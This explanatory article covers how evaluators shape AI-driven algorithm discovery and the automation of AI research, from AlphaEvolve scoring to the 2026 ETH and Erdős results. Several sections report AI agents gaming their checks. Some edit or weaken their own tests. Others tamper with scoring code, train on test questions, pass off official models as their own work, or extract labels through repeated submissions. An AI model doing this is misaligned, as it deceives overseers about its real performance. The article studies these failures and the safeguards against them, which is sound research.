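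Like any quick first test, the judge also rejects some good candidates, about two of the ten in the example. No exact test can check the judge's assessment of whether a research problem is worth solving, so that assessment is final.

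## How much human work goes into the objective and the evaluator?

Deciding which problem to solve is only the first of several decisions that people make for a search. The GPU load balancer that ran 13 times as fast as a leading AI company's code is a good example. The language model it serves consists of many parts called experts, and the balancer decides how many copies of each expert to make and which GPU holds each copy. The search took about five hours and cost less than $15. Cheng and colleagues also did this work themselves:

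| Work | What it involved for the load balancer |
|---|---|
| Choose the problem and a starting program | a slow open-source balancer |
| Pick the quantities to score | how even the load is, and how long the balancer takes to run |
| Write the evaluator | a 168-line simulator and a record of changing loads |
| Set the weights | equal weights, though the team struggled to choose them |
| Protect the measurement | keep other jobs from disturbing the timing |
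| Give hints | suggest proportional allocation once progress had stalled |
| Inspect and repair | require a copy of every expert, after a candidate gave 97% of them zero weight |

People may also have to protect parts of the code. On a different task, where OpenEvolve could rewrite whole files, one candidate deleted the variable that held the GPUs' memory limit and ignored the resulting error.

### What Google asks AlphaEvolve users to supply

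InfoQ's *Google's AlphaEvolve Reaches General Availability with Evolutionary Code Optimization as a Service* (2026) reports that any Google Cloud customer can now use AlphaEvolve. The service generates the candidates, but customers write the evaluator and run it on their own machines. They must also supply a working starting program, according to Google Cloud's *Overview of AlphaEvolve*.

The main requirement in Google Cloud's *Quantify the optimization target* is a single number that rises as solutions improve and that a program can compute without human help. The number can come from a formula, a performance test, a simulation or, for a machine-learning model, a test on held-out data. If none of these works, the customer must first build a surrogate or simulation. Each evaluation should take about ten minutes or less.

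Some goals have no formula, but an expert can still tell which of two results is better. For these goals, Google Cloud suggests having the expert compare many pairs of results, fitting a statistical model to the choices, and using that model to score results. The model is a surrogate for the expert's preferences and has the usual weaknesses of surrogates.

Google Cloud recommends three tiers of tests. The first checks that a candidate runs and is allowed to run, and a failure gets a score such as −10,000. The second checks correctness, with partial credit for passing some of the tests. The third measures performance.

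Human work continues after the search starts. Google Cloud's *Experimentation best practices* advises pausing to revise the problem description or the penalties if the scores show no clear trend after about 1,550 candidates. Google Cloud's *Use case implementation guidelines* warns that most interesting problems need more than one run.

### When one part of the score takes over

If a score is the sum of several sub-scores, the search may raise one and ignore the rest. Google Cloud's *Reward hacking prevention* recommends lowering that sub-score's weight and estimates that finding good weights may take two or three trial runs.

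Suppose we want a better load balancer for eight GPUs. Let *B* be the average load divided by the heaviest load, so a perfectly even spread has *B* = 1. Let *S* be the speed-up over the starting program. If the score is *B* + *S*, three candidates might compare like this:

| Program | *B* | Running time | *S* | *B* + *S* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting program | 0.66 | 20 ms | 1 | 1.66 |
| Real improvement | 0.90 | 10 ms | 2 | 2.90 |
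| Puts all the work on one GPU | 0.125 | 0.1 ms | 200 | 200.125 |

The third program is useless, but it wins easily because it has almost nothing to calculate. This can happen because *B* can't exceed 1, while *S* has no upper limit. Dividing each quantity by its starting value before adding them up, as Google Cloud's *Scoring approaches* advises, wouldn't help because *S* is already such a ratio.

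A smaller weight on speed helps only up to a point. If the score is *B* + *wS*, the real improvement wins when

0.90 + 2w > 0.125 + 200w,

which requires *w* to be less than about 0.0039. If another useless program ran ten times faster still, the weight would have to be about ten times smaller. By then, doubling the speed of a good program would add less than 0.001 to its score.

A hard constraint solves this problem. We can require *B* to be at least 0.66, the starting program's value, and score candidates as follows:

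- *S*, if *B* ≥ 0.66;
- *B* − 0.66, otherwise.

The useless program now scores −0.535 and the real improvement scores 2. Every valid program scores above zero and every invalid one below, so speed can't make up for a bad balance. Invalid programs still score higher as their balance improves, which gives the search a direction. This combines Google's advice to treat correctness as a hard gate with its seemingly conflicting advice to use graded penalties even for hard constraints.

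With the constraint, balance above 0.66 no longer raises the score, so a program with *B* = 0.66 that runs in 5 milliseconds scores 4 and beats the real improvement. A person still has to decide whether that is the right outcome, and raise the threshold if it isn't.

Another option is to limit how much speed can add. For a task that reorders database tables so that a language model can reuse more of its cached work, Cheng and colleagues used the score

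0.95 × (cache hit rate) + 0.05 / (1 + running time).

Even a program that ran instantly would gain only 0.05 from its speed.

### How much do hints and expertise help?

One of the clearest examples of a useful hint in the 67-problem study involves Nikodym sets. A *Nikodym set* is a set of points in a finite plane such that every point of the plane lies on a line whose other points all belong to the set. The plane has *q*² points, and the aim is to make the set as small as possible. When *q* is a square number, mathematicians already knew how to build sets of about *q*² − *q*<sup>3/2</sup> points.

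Without a hint, AlphaEvolve found only sets of size *q*² − O(*q* log *q*). Georgiev and colleagues then reran the experiment and told AlphaEvolve that a set of about *q*² − *q*<sup>3/2</sup> points was possible, but not how to build one. It immediately found sets of size *q*² − *cq*<sup>3/2</sup> for a small constant *c*, and eventually matched the known size. For *q* = 101² = 10,201, *q*<sup>3/2</sup> is about 1.03 million and *q* log *q* is about 94,000. If we ignore the constants, the sets found with the hint leave out about 11 times as many points.

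People could give this hint only because they already knew the answer. On an open problem, they would have to guess what size was possible.

Georgiev and colleagues also found that AlphaEvolve always did much better when the user was an expert on the problem, and that their own prompting improved with practice. They give no figures for either claim. A user's expertise could affect the choice of evaluator as well as the prompt.

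Gideoni and colleagues measured the effect of expert advice, but on a very small scale. ShinkaEvolve's usual prompt contains expert advice, and with it the system reached the best known packing of 26 circles in all three runs. With a minimal prompt, it did so in one of three. Even if the prompt made no difference, four successes in six runs would include all three expert-prompt runs one time in five. The same advice made both of the researchers' simple baselines slightly worse. The researchers suspect that the advice was written to correct mistakes that ShinkaEvolve tends to make.

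Hints also had mixed effects in the Berkeley experiments. After progress on the load balancer stalled, the hint about proportional allocation raised the score by 28%. On the task of copying data between clouds, a hint about sharing routes raised the score by 48%. But on the task of ordering database transactions, a hint about batching led to worse designs. Without it, OpenEvolve found a policy that was 30% faster. Cheng and colleagues therefore recommend starting without hints and adding them only when the search stalls.

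Changing the problem's formulation can matter more than any hint. In the uncertainty-principle problem, Gideoni and colleagues allowed eight terms in the formula instead of four and rescaled the terms to avoid numerical errors. This new formulation gained about 20 times as much as the search had. The search could not have made either of these changes, because both were changes to the evaluator.

### How long does the work take?

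The published estimates range from hours to months:

| Source | Human preparation |
|---|---|
| Georgiev and colleagues | up to a few hours per problem, on average |
| Cheng and colleagues | typically a few hours to a few days |
| *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* | many months |

None of these estimates is a careful measurement. Cheng and colleagues leave human effort out of their reported times because it is hard to measure consistently. Their estimate is also lower because several of their simulators came from published papers.

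The evaluator's code can be very short. The check for a valid circle packing, which Gideoni and colleagues print in full, has about a dozen lines. The load-balancing simulator has 168 lines, and the one for reordering database tables has about 200. But these counts don't show how long people spent deciding what to measure or how many loopholes they had to close.

A survey of more than 30 systems researchers found that they spent about 40% of their research time designing and testing solutions, the two stages that program search automates. They spent the rest on work such as formulating problems, building evaluators and writing papers. Even if those two stages took no time, a project would still take about 60% as long, so research would go at most about 1.67 times as fast.

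Companies that use AlphaEvolve describe a similar division of work. JetBrains, which makes programming tools, told Google, "Engineers still own the benchmark, review, and release decision." InfoQ cautions that such accounts are customer testimonials on Google's own blog.

### Can models write the evaluator?

A coding agent can already do some of this work. Google Cloud's *Use AlphaEvolve* describes instructions that let a coding assistant configure an experiment, run it and advise on the evaluator, though only for Python code. In Janus and DuoArchitect, models wrote surrogates and fast tests, but a separate evaluator selected which candidates to keep.

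Language models were already writing objectives in 2023, when Eureka used one to evolve reward functions, the code that scores a reinforcement-learning agent's performance. A search for better reward functions still needs a separate measure to compare them.

Du, Yu and colleagues (2025) describe a system called SAGA in *Accelerating Scientific Discovery with Autonomous Goal-evolving Agents*. An inner loop searches for candidates that score well. An outer loop of AI agents then examines the results, proposes new objectives and writes code to score candidates against them. Scientists can help with both the analysis and the choice of objectives, comment only on the analysis, or leave everything to the agents.

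For antibiotics, people set the initial goals of killing *E. coli* and avoiding toxicity and known drug structures. When these goals stayed fixed, the search over-optimised predicted antibacterial activity and proposed molecules that were less suitable as drugs. The agents, running without human help, identified this conflict and added a score for how well a molecule resists being broken down in the body. Experts later confirmed that the score was correct.

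As a final check, the researchers made 28 of SAGA's molecules and tested them in the laboratory. Four stopped more than 80% of bacterial growth when combined with a substance that weakens the bacteria's outer membrane. Only one of the four had minimal toxicity to human cells at its effective dose. SAGA automated much of the work on the objectives, but the scores it wrote couldn't replace these experiments.

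### Who checks a generated evaluator?

One simple safeguard is to test the evaluator on examples. *How Agents Teach Themselves* (tianpan.co, 2026) describes Self-Challenging Agents, in which a model writes a task, a program to check the answer, one correct solution and three incorrect ones. The system accepts the task only if the checker passes the correct solution and rejects the other three. This catches checkers that accept everything. But if the model misunderstands the task, its checker and examples can be consistent but wrong.

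In *Self-Authored Verification Is Unreliable in Heuristic Self-Improving Agents*, Guo, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when an agent controls both a program and the tests that score it. Seven language models wrote programs to play five Atari games and could edit both the programs and the tests in each of ten rounds. The researchers measured the programs' real performance separately and never showed it to the models.

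All 35 final programs scored at least 0.70 out of 1 on their own tests, yet 15 played worse than random. Six of the 15 were Pong programs that lost every point, which is only slightly worse than random play. GPT-5.5's programs got full marks on their own tests in all five games, but two did worse than random. Some of the gap may come from unfamiliar conditions, because the hidden games differed from those the models could test on, for example by sometimes repeating the player's last action. A good test would have allowed for such differences.

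Stricter rules for the tests didn't reliably help. In experiments with the game Breakout, one rule forbade edits that weakened the tests, and another, tried separately, required each program to beat a trivial one. Under each rule, four of six models did worse than with no rule.

Guo and colleagues also give a general limit. Let α be the probability that a rule rejects a harmless edit and β the probability that it accepts a harmful one. If the rule uses only evidence the agent can see, then

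α + β ≥ 1 − TV,

where TV is the largest difference between the probabilities of any observable event in the two cases. If TV is 0.2, a rule that rejects only 10% of harmless edits must accept at least 70% of harmful ones. Asking the agent to examine the same evidence more carefully can't overcome this limit.

The researchers' remedy is a hidden test that the agent can't edit. It compares each new program with the current one and tells the agent only whether the new one was accepted. On Breakout, this improved the average result for all six models, from 7.9 to 30.0 in the best case. But when each method got the same number of proposals, the average score was 7.7 with no protection, 13.9 when the agent's own tests decided whether to keep the old program, and 15.4 with the hidden test. About four fifths of the gain therefore came from the option of keeping the old program, which doesn't require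 an outside check. That comparison covered only one game and four models.

The hidden test could also be wrong. It accepted one edit because the program's test score rose from 12.7 to 14.2, even though its real performance fell from 17.6 to 13.8.

Other researchers are trying to make evaluators improve along with the agents. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (2026) changes the evaluator only between stages of the search, so the same evaluator scores every candidate within a stage. Its coding agents beat an earlier system on two benchmarks, where known answers provided an independent check. The method also improved written papers and proofs, which no fixed benchmark could score directly.

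Models can therefore write much of the evaluator's code, but someone still has to check that it measures the right thing. Formal specifications need the same check, since many of those Claude Opus 4.8 wrote failed an audit. The labour this takes depends on the problem. Atari games have a built-in score, so a hidden test requires little more than playing extra games, whereas SAGA's antibiotics had to be made and tested in a laboratory.

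## Can AI discover algorithms without an evaluator in the loop?

Since a good evaluator takes so much work to build, a search that could do without one would be very useful. In October 2026, AI models at OpenAI and Anthropic found algorithms whose advantage no running program could have measured. Whether the models needed an evaluator depends on what the evaluation is for, because it has three uses:

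| Use | When it happens | Verdicts needed | What matters most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training the model | before it starts on the problem | very many, on other problems | low cost |
| Steering the search | while it works on the problem | at least one per candidate | low cost and a dense signal |
| Accepting the result | at the end | one or a few | exactness |

AlphaEvolve usually uses one evaluator both to steer the search and to accept results, so that evaluator has to be fast and exact. AlphaProof also used Lean for both. Other searches use separate evaluators, since a check that takes a month is too slow for steering but can still be used to accept a single result. In the search for MAX-4-CUT gadgets, a fast checker steered the search and a slow brute-force program confirmed the final result.

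### Speed-ups that no benchmark could measure

3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether some setting of *n* on-off switches satisfies a list of conditions, each involving three of the switches. Trying every setting takes 2<sup>n</sup> attempts. In 1999, Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed the *Exponential Time Hypothesis* (ETH), which holds that, for some constant *c* above zero, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs time 2<sup>cn</sup>. Under ETH, better algorithms could lower the exponent, but never below a fixed fraction of *n*. According to Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026), Anthropic counted more than 800 papers that assume ETH or something stronger.

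One algorithm is enough to refute the hypothesis, just as one packing is enough to prove a bound. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post by the computer scientist Lance Fortnow, gives the running time of OpenAI's algorithm for *n* switches and *m* conditions as

(n + m)<sup>O(1)</sup> · 2<sup>O(n log log n / √(log n))</sup>.

The algorithm also counts the solutions. Anthropic's does too, and Novaknown lists the same exponent for it. As *n* grows, log log *n* / √(log *n*) shrinks towards zero, so the exponent eventually drops below *cn* for every positive *c*.

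"Eventually" can mean at enormous sizes. OpenAI's Lean proof covers a slightly slower bound, with (log log *n*)² in place of log log *n*. If we set the hidden constants to 1 and use logarithms to base 2, the exponents are:

| Number of switches *n* | Exponent in OpenAI's paper | Exponent in its Lean proof |
|---|---|---|
| 2<sup>16</sup> | *n* | 4*n* |
| 2<sup>256</sup> | 0.5*n* | 4*n* |
| 2<sup>65,536</sup> | 0.06*n* | *n* |
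| 2<sup>1,048,576</sup> | 0.02*n* | 0.39*n* |

Trying every setting has exponent *n*, so on these assumptions the bound in Lean is lower only when *n* exceeds 2<sup>65,536</sup>. The bound still refutes ETH because its exponent also keeps shrinking relative to *n* as *n* grows.

In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculated how large an input must be before the algorithm stops trying every setting. The version that achieves the paper's bound does so only for inputs with at least 2<sup>131,071</sup> variables or clauses, a number with more than 39,000 digits. On any input that fits in a computer's memory, it is an exhaustive search. One of the most surprising algorithms in computer science would therefore have performed no better than brute force on a benchmark. The benchmark also couldn't have tested whether the new part gives correct answers, because that part would never have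 run.

OpenAI had published two other asymptotic results on 6 October. One concerns the Fourier transform, which turns *n* samples of a signal into the strengths of *n* frequencies. Each output depends on all *n* inputs, so the obvious method takes about *n*² steps, while the fast Fourier transform takes about *n* log *n*. Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (2026) covers the AI-generated algorithm, which takes very slightly fewer steps than the fast Fourier transform. On 24 November, OpenAI settled how many operations are needed by linear circuits, which can only add numbers and multiply them by constants. Andreas Maier reports in *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims...* (2026) that about *n*√(log *n*) operations are enough and that no such circuit can do better. Ignoring constant factors, which could easily cancel the improvement, that is about 4.5 times fewer operations than the fast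 Fourier transform for a million samples. No benchmark could establish the lower limit, because it applies to every possible linear circuit.

The other October algorithm multiplies two *n*-digit numbers, also in very slightly fewer than *n* log *n* steps. The mathematician David Harvey noted that experts had widely believed *n* log *n* was the best possible. Timing the program at a few sizes couldn't have shown they were wrong, because over any limited range, a slightly slower-growing formula with a larger constant can give almost the same times.

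### What role did checking play?

According to Anthropic's *A 2<sup>o(n)</sup> Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), an internal version of Claude found the paper's core algorithm on 16 October, using 14 million output tokens and "no human input". Researchers then worked with Claude on the presentation. Anthropic doesn't disclose in the provenance statement how many attempts it made, or whether Claude could run code or Lean during the search. At roughly 500 tokens a page, 14 million tokens would fill 28,000 pages, so even a single attempt could have included many discarded ideas.

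According to Novaknown, OpenAI's model found its algorithm on the same day, and the company spent ten days rewriting a first version that *Science* described as "completely unreadable". OpenAI doesn't appear to have disclosed the number of attempts or any use of a proof checker during the search, for this result or for the two algorithms of 6 October.

Nobody outside the companies can rule out that Lean helped steer these searches, but its documented role is checking finished results. Both companies released Lean proofs with their ETH papers, and OpenAI's later Fourier result also has one.

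Szeider found that the formal statement in OpenAI's proof correctly expresses the intended result, with the slower bound. At Anthropic, AI models wrote the Lean proof, and other instances of the same models reviewed it and compared it with the printed one. Lean checked the steps, so the formal theorem holds even if the printed argument differs, as with Navier–Stokes. Novaknown's headline misleadingly makes it sound as though Claude simply approved its own work.

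Both formal proofs measure time on a theoretical machine, whereas the papers describe an ordinary computer. On 6 November, Carlos Toledo, who independently replicated the work using Claude agents, reported checks that connect the two, though some of the connecting steps are still in prose. This gap matters little for ETH because standard machine models can simulate one another with at most a polynomial slowdown, which can't turn a subexponential running time into an exponential one.

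People have been slower to reach a verdict on the original papers. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* calls its manuscripts "raw research data" and asks outside experts to organise groups to understand them. For ETH, those experts are Ryan Williams and the two people who proposed the hypothesis. In *Message to the TCS Community on ETH*, they explained their role and invited colleagues to take part. They have stressed that their involvement doesn't certify the result, and by late November they had not issued a report.

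Within two days, Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali had posted follow-up proofs that were simpler but had weaker bounds. A month after the announcements, *An elementary refutation of ETH* (Cook, 2026) described another simpler refutation. People who want to know why the hypothesis is false can therefore start with a much more readable argument than the models produced.

A reader can also check every step of a proof without understanding it. In Computational Complexity's *Reading Messy Proofs* (2026), Fortnow recalls spending many hours as a student on an early manuscript by Johan Håstad, until every step seemed right. Fortnow's adviser then asked for the intuition behind the proof, and Fortnow "had nothing".

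### A proof that experts accepted by reading it

In May 2026, experts accepted another AI result before any proof checker had confirmed it. The result concerned a question Paul Erdős studied in 1946: among *n* points on a flat surface, how many pairs can be exactly one unit apart? A row of points spaced one unit apart has *n* − 1 such pairs, and a square grid with the same spacing has 2*n* − 2√*n*. Erdős conjectured that the largest possible count is n<sup>1+o(1)</sup>, meaning that the exponent approaches 1 as *n* grows.

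An internal, general-purpose reasoning model at OpenAI disproved Erdős's planar unit distance conjecture. Particle.news' *OpenAI Model Disproves Erdős’s Planar Unit Distance Conjecture* reports that the model's proof gives infinitely many sets of *n* points with about n<sup>1.014</sup> unit distances. Numerical scoring would probably have missed this result too, because the extra factor, n<sup>0.014</sup>, doesn't reach 2 until there are about 3 × 10<sup>21</sup> points. No single set could disprove the conjecture anyway, since it concerns what happens as *n* grows without limit.

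Mathematicians read the proof, cleaned it up and wrote a companion paper. Noga Alon, quoted in OpenAI's *Accelerating scientific discovery*, calls it "an outstanding achievement" that cleverly applies tools from algebraic number theory. Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* reports that Thomas Bloom, who maintains a database of Erdős's problems, wrote in the companion paper that people still play a vital role in digesting and improving such a proof. A Lean check followed the expert review. As with the ETH result, OpenAI doesn't appear to have disclosed how many attempts the model made or what feedback it received.

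Unlike Lean, an expert reader can recognize that a result is already known. In October 2025, an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open Erdős problems. According to Live in the Future (2026), Bloom soon showed that the model had only found solutions already in the literature. Lean would have accepted a correct proof for any of these problems.

On the other hand, experts miss errors. László Babai presented a fast algorithm for deciding whether two networks have the same structure, and 14 months passed before Harald Helfgott found a serious mistake in the analysis, which Babai then repaired. The claim about the algorithm's speed was also asymptotic, so no benchmark could have exposed the mistake earlier.

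Experts might also have been poor guides during the search for the Erdős proof. The Harvard mathematician Melanie Matchett Wood thinks that people made little progress partly because they believed the conjecture. A judge trained to predict their opinions could have given low scores to attempts to disprove it. The experts' belief did no lasting harm once they had a finished proof to read.

### Has the evaluator disappeared or moved inside the model?

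One interpretation of these results is that reasoning models have made algorithm discovery less dependent on evaluators. FunSearch needed a score that rewarded partial progress. For the ETH and Erdős problems, nobody appears to have written such a score, and it's hard to see what it would have measured. The models must have had some other way to distinguish promising arguments from ones that would fail.

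The other reading is that the model now contains the evaluator. Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps and the model gets each one wrong 1% of the time. The chance that the whole argument is right is 0.99<sup>1,000</sup>, or about 1 in 23,000. If the model notices and corrects nine out of ten errors, the chance rises to 37%. A model that can produce long proofs therefore needs to be good at checking its own steps, unless something else checks them.

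Training is a likely source of that ability. Developers commonly train reasoning models on mathematics and programming problems, where a program can check the answer, and reinforce the reasoning that led to correct answers. This can produce reasoning that resembles a search. On 3-SAT puzzles, the 2025 model DeepSeek R1 wrote out what looked like a tree search with backtracking, and it did much better than the other models tested. But the training of the internal models behind the 2026 results isn't public, so the link between their ability and training on checkable problems is an inference.

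Models can also build evaluators as they work. Anthropic describes how a research version of Claude found a new lower bound connected with the Riemann zeta function. Claude first tried 650 ideas, and none worked. When an employee asked it to try again, it coordinated about 60 subagents for a day and a half. The employee, who isn't a mathematician, mostly sent encouragement such as "keep going". The subagents wrote hundreds of Python scripts, ran thousands of numerical checks against known zeros of the function, and refereed one another's work.

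Those numerical checks were easy to run and could show that an idea was wrong, but they couldn't prove that it was right. The search still had evaluators in its loop, even though nobody had to design a scoring function in advance. Larger searches need a way to sort good work from bad even more. Quanta Magazine reports that OpenAI used 10,000 agents on the Navier–Stokes equations, far too many for people to read everything they wrote.

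The second reading explains more of the evidence, but it doesn't make the first one wrong. An ability learned on problems with known answers evidently carries over to previously unsolved problems, without a new evaluator for each. That removes much of the preparation that AlphaEvolve requires. Researchers could test how much of the ability is internal by giving the same model the same problems and token budget, with and without access to code and Lean. Neither company appears to have published such a comparison.

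The results also all come from fields where a proof can establish that an algorithm is an improvement. Researchers can prove that a 3-SAT algorithm is faster on sufficiently large inputs, but they still have to run a solver to find out whether it will be faster on the circuits an engineering team needs to check next month.

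## Does having an evaluator predict which AI research tasks are automated first?

Most AI research resembles that engineering problem more than the mathematics. Nobody can prove that a new training method will produce a better language model, so researchers have to train one and test it. A test can take seconds for a GPU kernel and weeks for a large model. Some research tasks, such as choosing what to study, have no test.

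These differences suggest that, among AI research tasks that are about equally hard for people, AI will automate those with fast, objective scores first. A task counts as automated if AI does it as well as skilled people do, without anyone steering each step. The tasks have to be similarly hard because AI may master an easy task early even if nobody can score it objectively. This forecast covers the order of automation, not the dates. *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law* goes further and predicts that AI will solve every solvable task that is easy to verify, which would give it a "jagged edge" of much greater ability on those tasks than on others.

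### Two reasons to expect it

The first reason is that developers can train a model on a scored task by reinforcing whatever raised the score. Suppose this takes a million scored attempts. With 1,000 machines, scoring them all takes about 83 minutes if each attempt takes five seconds to score, but about seven months if each takes five hours.

The second reason is that an agent able to score its own attempts can search at run time, making many attempts and keeping the best, even on a task its training never covered. Google Research's *Accelerating scientific discovery with AI-powered empirical software* describes this kind of search over programs for "scorable" tasks. Google says the search cuts months of exploration to hours or days.

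Search requires a way to score the task at hand, but a model may be able to learn skills on scored tasks and apply them to tasks without scores, as seems to have happened with the proofs of autumn 2026. If so, whether a task has its own evaluator matters less for how soon it is automated.

### Can agents train a better model?

*Post-training* turns a raw language model, which only continues text, into a useful assistant. In *PostTrainBench* (2026), Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues gave AI agents a small raw model, one benchmark to improve it on, and ten hours with one GPU. Across four models and seven benchmarks, the best agent, Claude Opus 4.6, reached a weighted average of 23.2%. The developers' post-trained versions averaged 51.1%. The raw models scored 7.5%, or 18.1% when the prompt included a few worked examples.

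All seven benchmarks have automatic scores, but two rely on a language model as judge. If exact scoring were decisive, those two should have gone worst. The last column shows how much of the gap between the raw and official models the agent closed:

| Skill | Scored by | Raw | Agent | Official | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calling functions | exact match | 1.5 | 75.9 | 85.0 | 89% |
| Graduate-level science | exact match | 8.5 | 25.5 | 36.2 | 61% |
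| School mathematics | exact match | 20.4 | 41.0 | 87.0 | 31% |
| Health advice | language model | 9.5 | 18.8 | 43.3 | 28% |
| Coding | running the code | 12.8 | 24.7 | 71.5 | 20% |
| Competition mathematics | exact match | 1.7 | 5.0 | 29.2 | 12% |
| Creative writing | language model | 1.3 | 7.8 | 70.2 | 9% |

The two judged skills came fourth and last, which weakly supports the forecast. The spread among the other five is much larger, so how hard a skill is to teach in ten hours probably mattered more. The science result is also less impressive than it looks, because random guessing would score 25%. The raw models scored below that partly because they often failed to answer in the required format.

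Agents sometimes beat a model's developers on narrow targets. One agent trained Google's Gemma-3-4B to score 89% on function calling, compared with 67% for Google's own version. But Google was training a general assistant, while the agent was optimizing for a single score.

Seven months later, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) reported a much stronger result in *Athanor*. Four Claude Opus 5.5 agents, each with eight GPUs, had 104 hours to improve one raw model at six skills at once. They raised its average score from 15.9 to 67.3, compared with 66.5 for the vendor's official version. On a held-out set of questions that the agents didn't know existed, their model scored 48.2 and the official one 47.9. The differences are small, and the official model was slightly ahead with the settings used during the search, so the agents matched it rather than beat it. The whole project cost about $12,000.

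The improvement since March is not due to better models alone. The agents had about 330 times as much GPU time as those in *PostTrainBench*, along with starter code and a system that ran their experiments reliably. They also used public training data, much of it produced with stronger models.

The evaluator in this study was far from ideal because the agents had to train a model before they could score an idea, and the scores were noisy and covered only part of each skill. The team requested 255 full evaluations, or one every 24 minutes on average, whereas FunSearch made about a million. Capable agents can evidently manage with a mediocre evaluator if they waste few attempts.

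But the agents mostly recombined known methods. All four settled on the same public dataset within the first hour and tried few alternatives. They noticed when training examples were too long or in the wrong format, but rarely checked whether the answers in them were correct.

Both studies also needed safeguards against cheating. Rank and colleagues found that some agents trained on the test questions or submitted an official model as their own work. In *RewardHackingAgents* (2026), Atinafu and Cohen let agents built on two small language models edit the code that scored them, and the agents tried to change it in half of the runs. Locking the scoring code stopped the tampering but made the typical run 25–31% longer.

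### Alignment research with a score

Alignment research aims to make AI systems behave as people intend. One of its problems is how people could supervise systems more capable than themselves. Wen, Qiu and colleagues studied a small version of it in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, where a weak model labels examples and a strong model has to learn from those imperfect labels. The score is the *performance gap recovered*:

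PGR = (student − weak teacher) / (ceiling − weak teacher),

where the ceiling is the strong model's accuracy after training on correct labels. If the teacher is right 60% of the time, the ceiling is 80% and the student reaches 75%, the PGR is 0.75.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and scored 0.23 on a dataset of people's preferences between chat responses. Nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents then worked in parallel for five days, or 800 agent-hours, and scored 0.97 at a cost of about $18,000. The agents had an advantage in this comparison because they had more working time and could invent new methods.

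The agents could also submit answers to the test as often as they liked. Some tried many random seeds and kept the one that happened to score best. Others worked out the correct labels by changing one answer at a time and watching the score. None of the researchers had predicted these tricks, and patching the environment led to new ones.

The best method also worked on mathematics and coding data, so its score didn't come only from such tricks. But another top method's excellent score on small models did not yet translate into a better product. The method gained only 0.5 points, within the noise, when the researchers tried it on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production system. They suspect that they adapted it poorly.

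In August 2026, Anthropic extended the approach to ten alignment failures, including deception, sycophancy and privacy violations. For each failure, Claude trained small models to do better on several public benchmarks, closing 26% to 96% of the gap to a perfect score. Its best methods also worked on benchmarks it had not seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

On deception, Claude closed an average of 85% of the gap, while proposals from six experienced researchers closed an average of 20%. But the researchers had at most eight hours and couldn't revise their proposals after seeing results, whereas Claude made more than 150 attempts in one run. Claude's advantage may therefore reflect having an evaluator as much as any difference in research skill. The difference was also smaller between the best results, with Claude's best method performing only 20% better than the best human proposal.

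In a more realistic test, Claude Sonnet 5 worked for 60 hours on an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8 that had not received most of its alignment training. Sonnet 5 closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the version of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic released.

### Nine research tasks compared

Other benchmarks cover the engineering side of AI research. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) reports that the top score on MLE-bench, a set of machine-learning competitions, rose from 17% in October 2024 to 64% by February 2026. The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark (2025), as Peng and Wang describe it, tests whether agents can reproduce known improvements to NanoGPT, a small language model that people compete to train as fast as possible. The models of 2025 struggled to do this even with detailed hints.

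Researchers can get a clearer score for data selection by holding everything else fixed, so that only the choice of training data can change the result. *MMPostTrainBench* (2026) describes a benchmark, RSIBench-Data, that does this.

The main tasks of AI research compare roughly as follows:

| Task | Usual score | Measured automation |
|---|---|---|
| GPU kernels | seconds to minutes; easy to exploit | GPT-5.5 beat PyTorch on 53% of problems |
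| Training speed | minutes on a small model; hard to dispute | agents of 2025 struggled to reproduce known gains |
| Tuning and model building | minutes to hours; some noise | MLE-bench rose from 17% to 64% |
| Data selection | hours; noisy | agents chose data well enough to match an official model |
| Architecture | hours on small models, weeks on large ones | not tested separately in these studies |
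| Experiment design | none of its own, only the final result | agents designed their own experiments |
| Interpretation of results | no agreed score | agents analysed their results, but some AI-written papers made unsupported claims |
| Choice of problem | none | people chose the overall goal in every study here |
| Alignment research | hours if a benchmark exists; otherwise none | agents closed 26–96% of the gap on ten failures |

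The two ends of the table fit the forecast. AI does a lot of the work on GPU kernels and tuning, while people still choose the problems. The middle fits less well. Zhou and colleagues point out that people can compare NanoGPT runs by a single measure of error, but post-training has no measure that is as easy to apply. Yet agents matched an official model at post-training in 2026, after struggling with NanoGPT in 2025. The later agents were much stronger, so the two results don't compare the tasks fairly, but they do suggest that a year of progress in models can outweigh a large difference in evaluators.

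### What Google reports about its own research

Benchmarks test tasks separately that laboratories normally combine. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report from October, found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", although AI was automating some components. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026) reports that AI wrote most of Google DeepMind's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute.

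That figure fits poorly with a simple version of the forecast, because software is one of the easiest things to test automatically. The likely explanation is that tests check whether a change works, but not whether it was worth making or fits the team's plans, so people may be judging those things themselves.

By the end of November, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, was describing recursive self-improvement as a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) explains the term as AI helping scientists to design, train and debug its successors. His statement may reflect a real change since October, when Google was reporting on an earlier model. Both statements could also be true of the same period, because AI can contribute a great deal to a project without making it much faster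 overall. The interview is weaker evidence than the report because it includes no comparable measurement.

### Does the evidence support the forecast?

The evidence comes from a biased selection of tasks. *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law* notes that virtually all popular AI benchmarks of the past decade are quick and objective to score, and that benchmarks without these properties would struggle to become popular. Suppose AI had automated half of the research tasks that have evaluators and half of those that don't. The benchmarks would show dozens of successes on the first group and almost none on the second, so having an evaluator would seem to predict which tasks are automated first even though it had made no difference.

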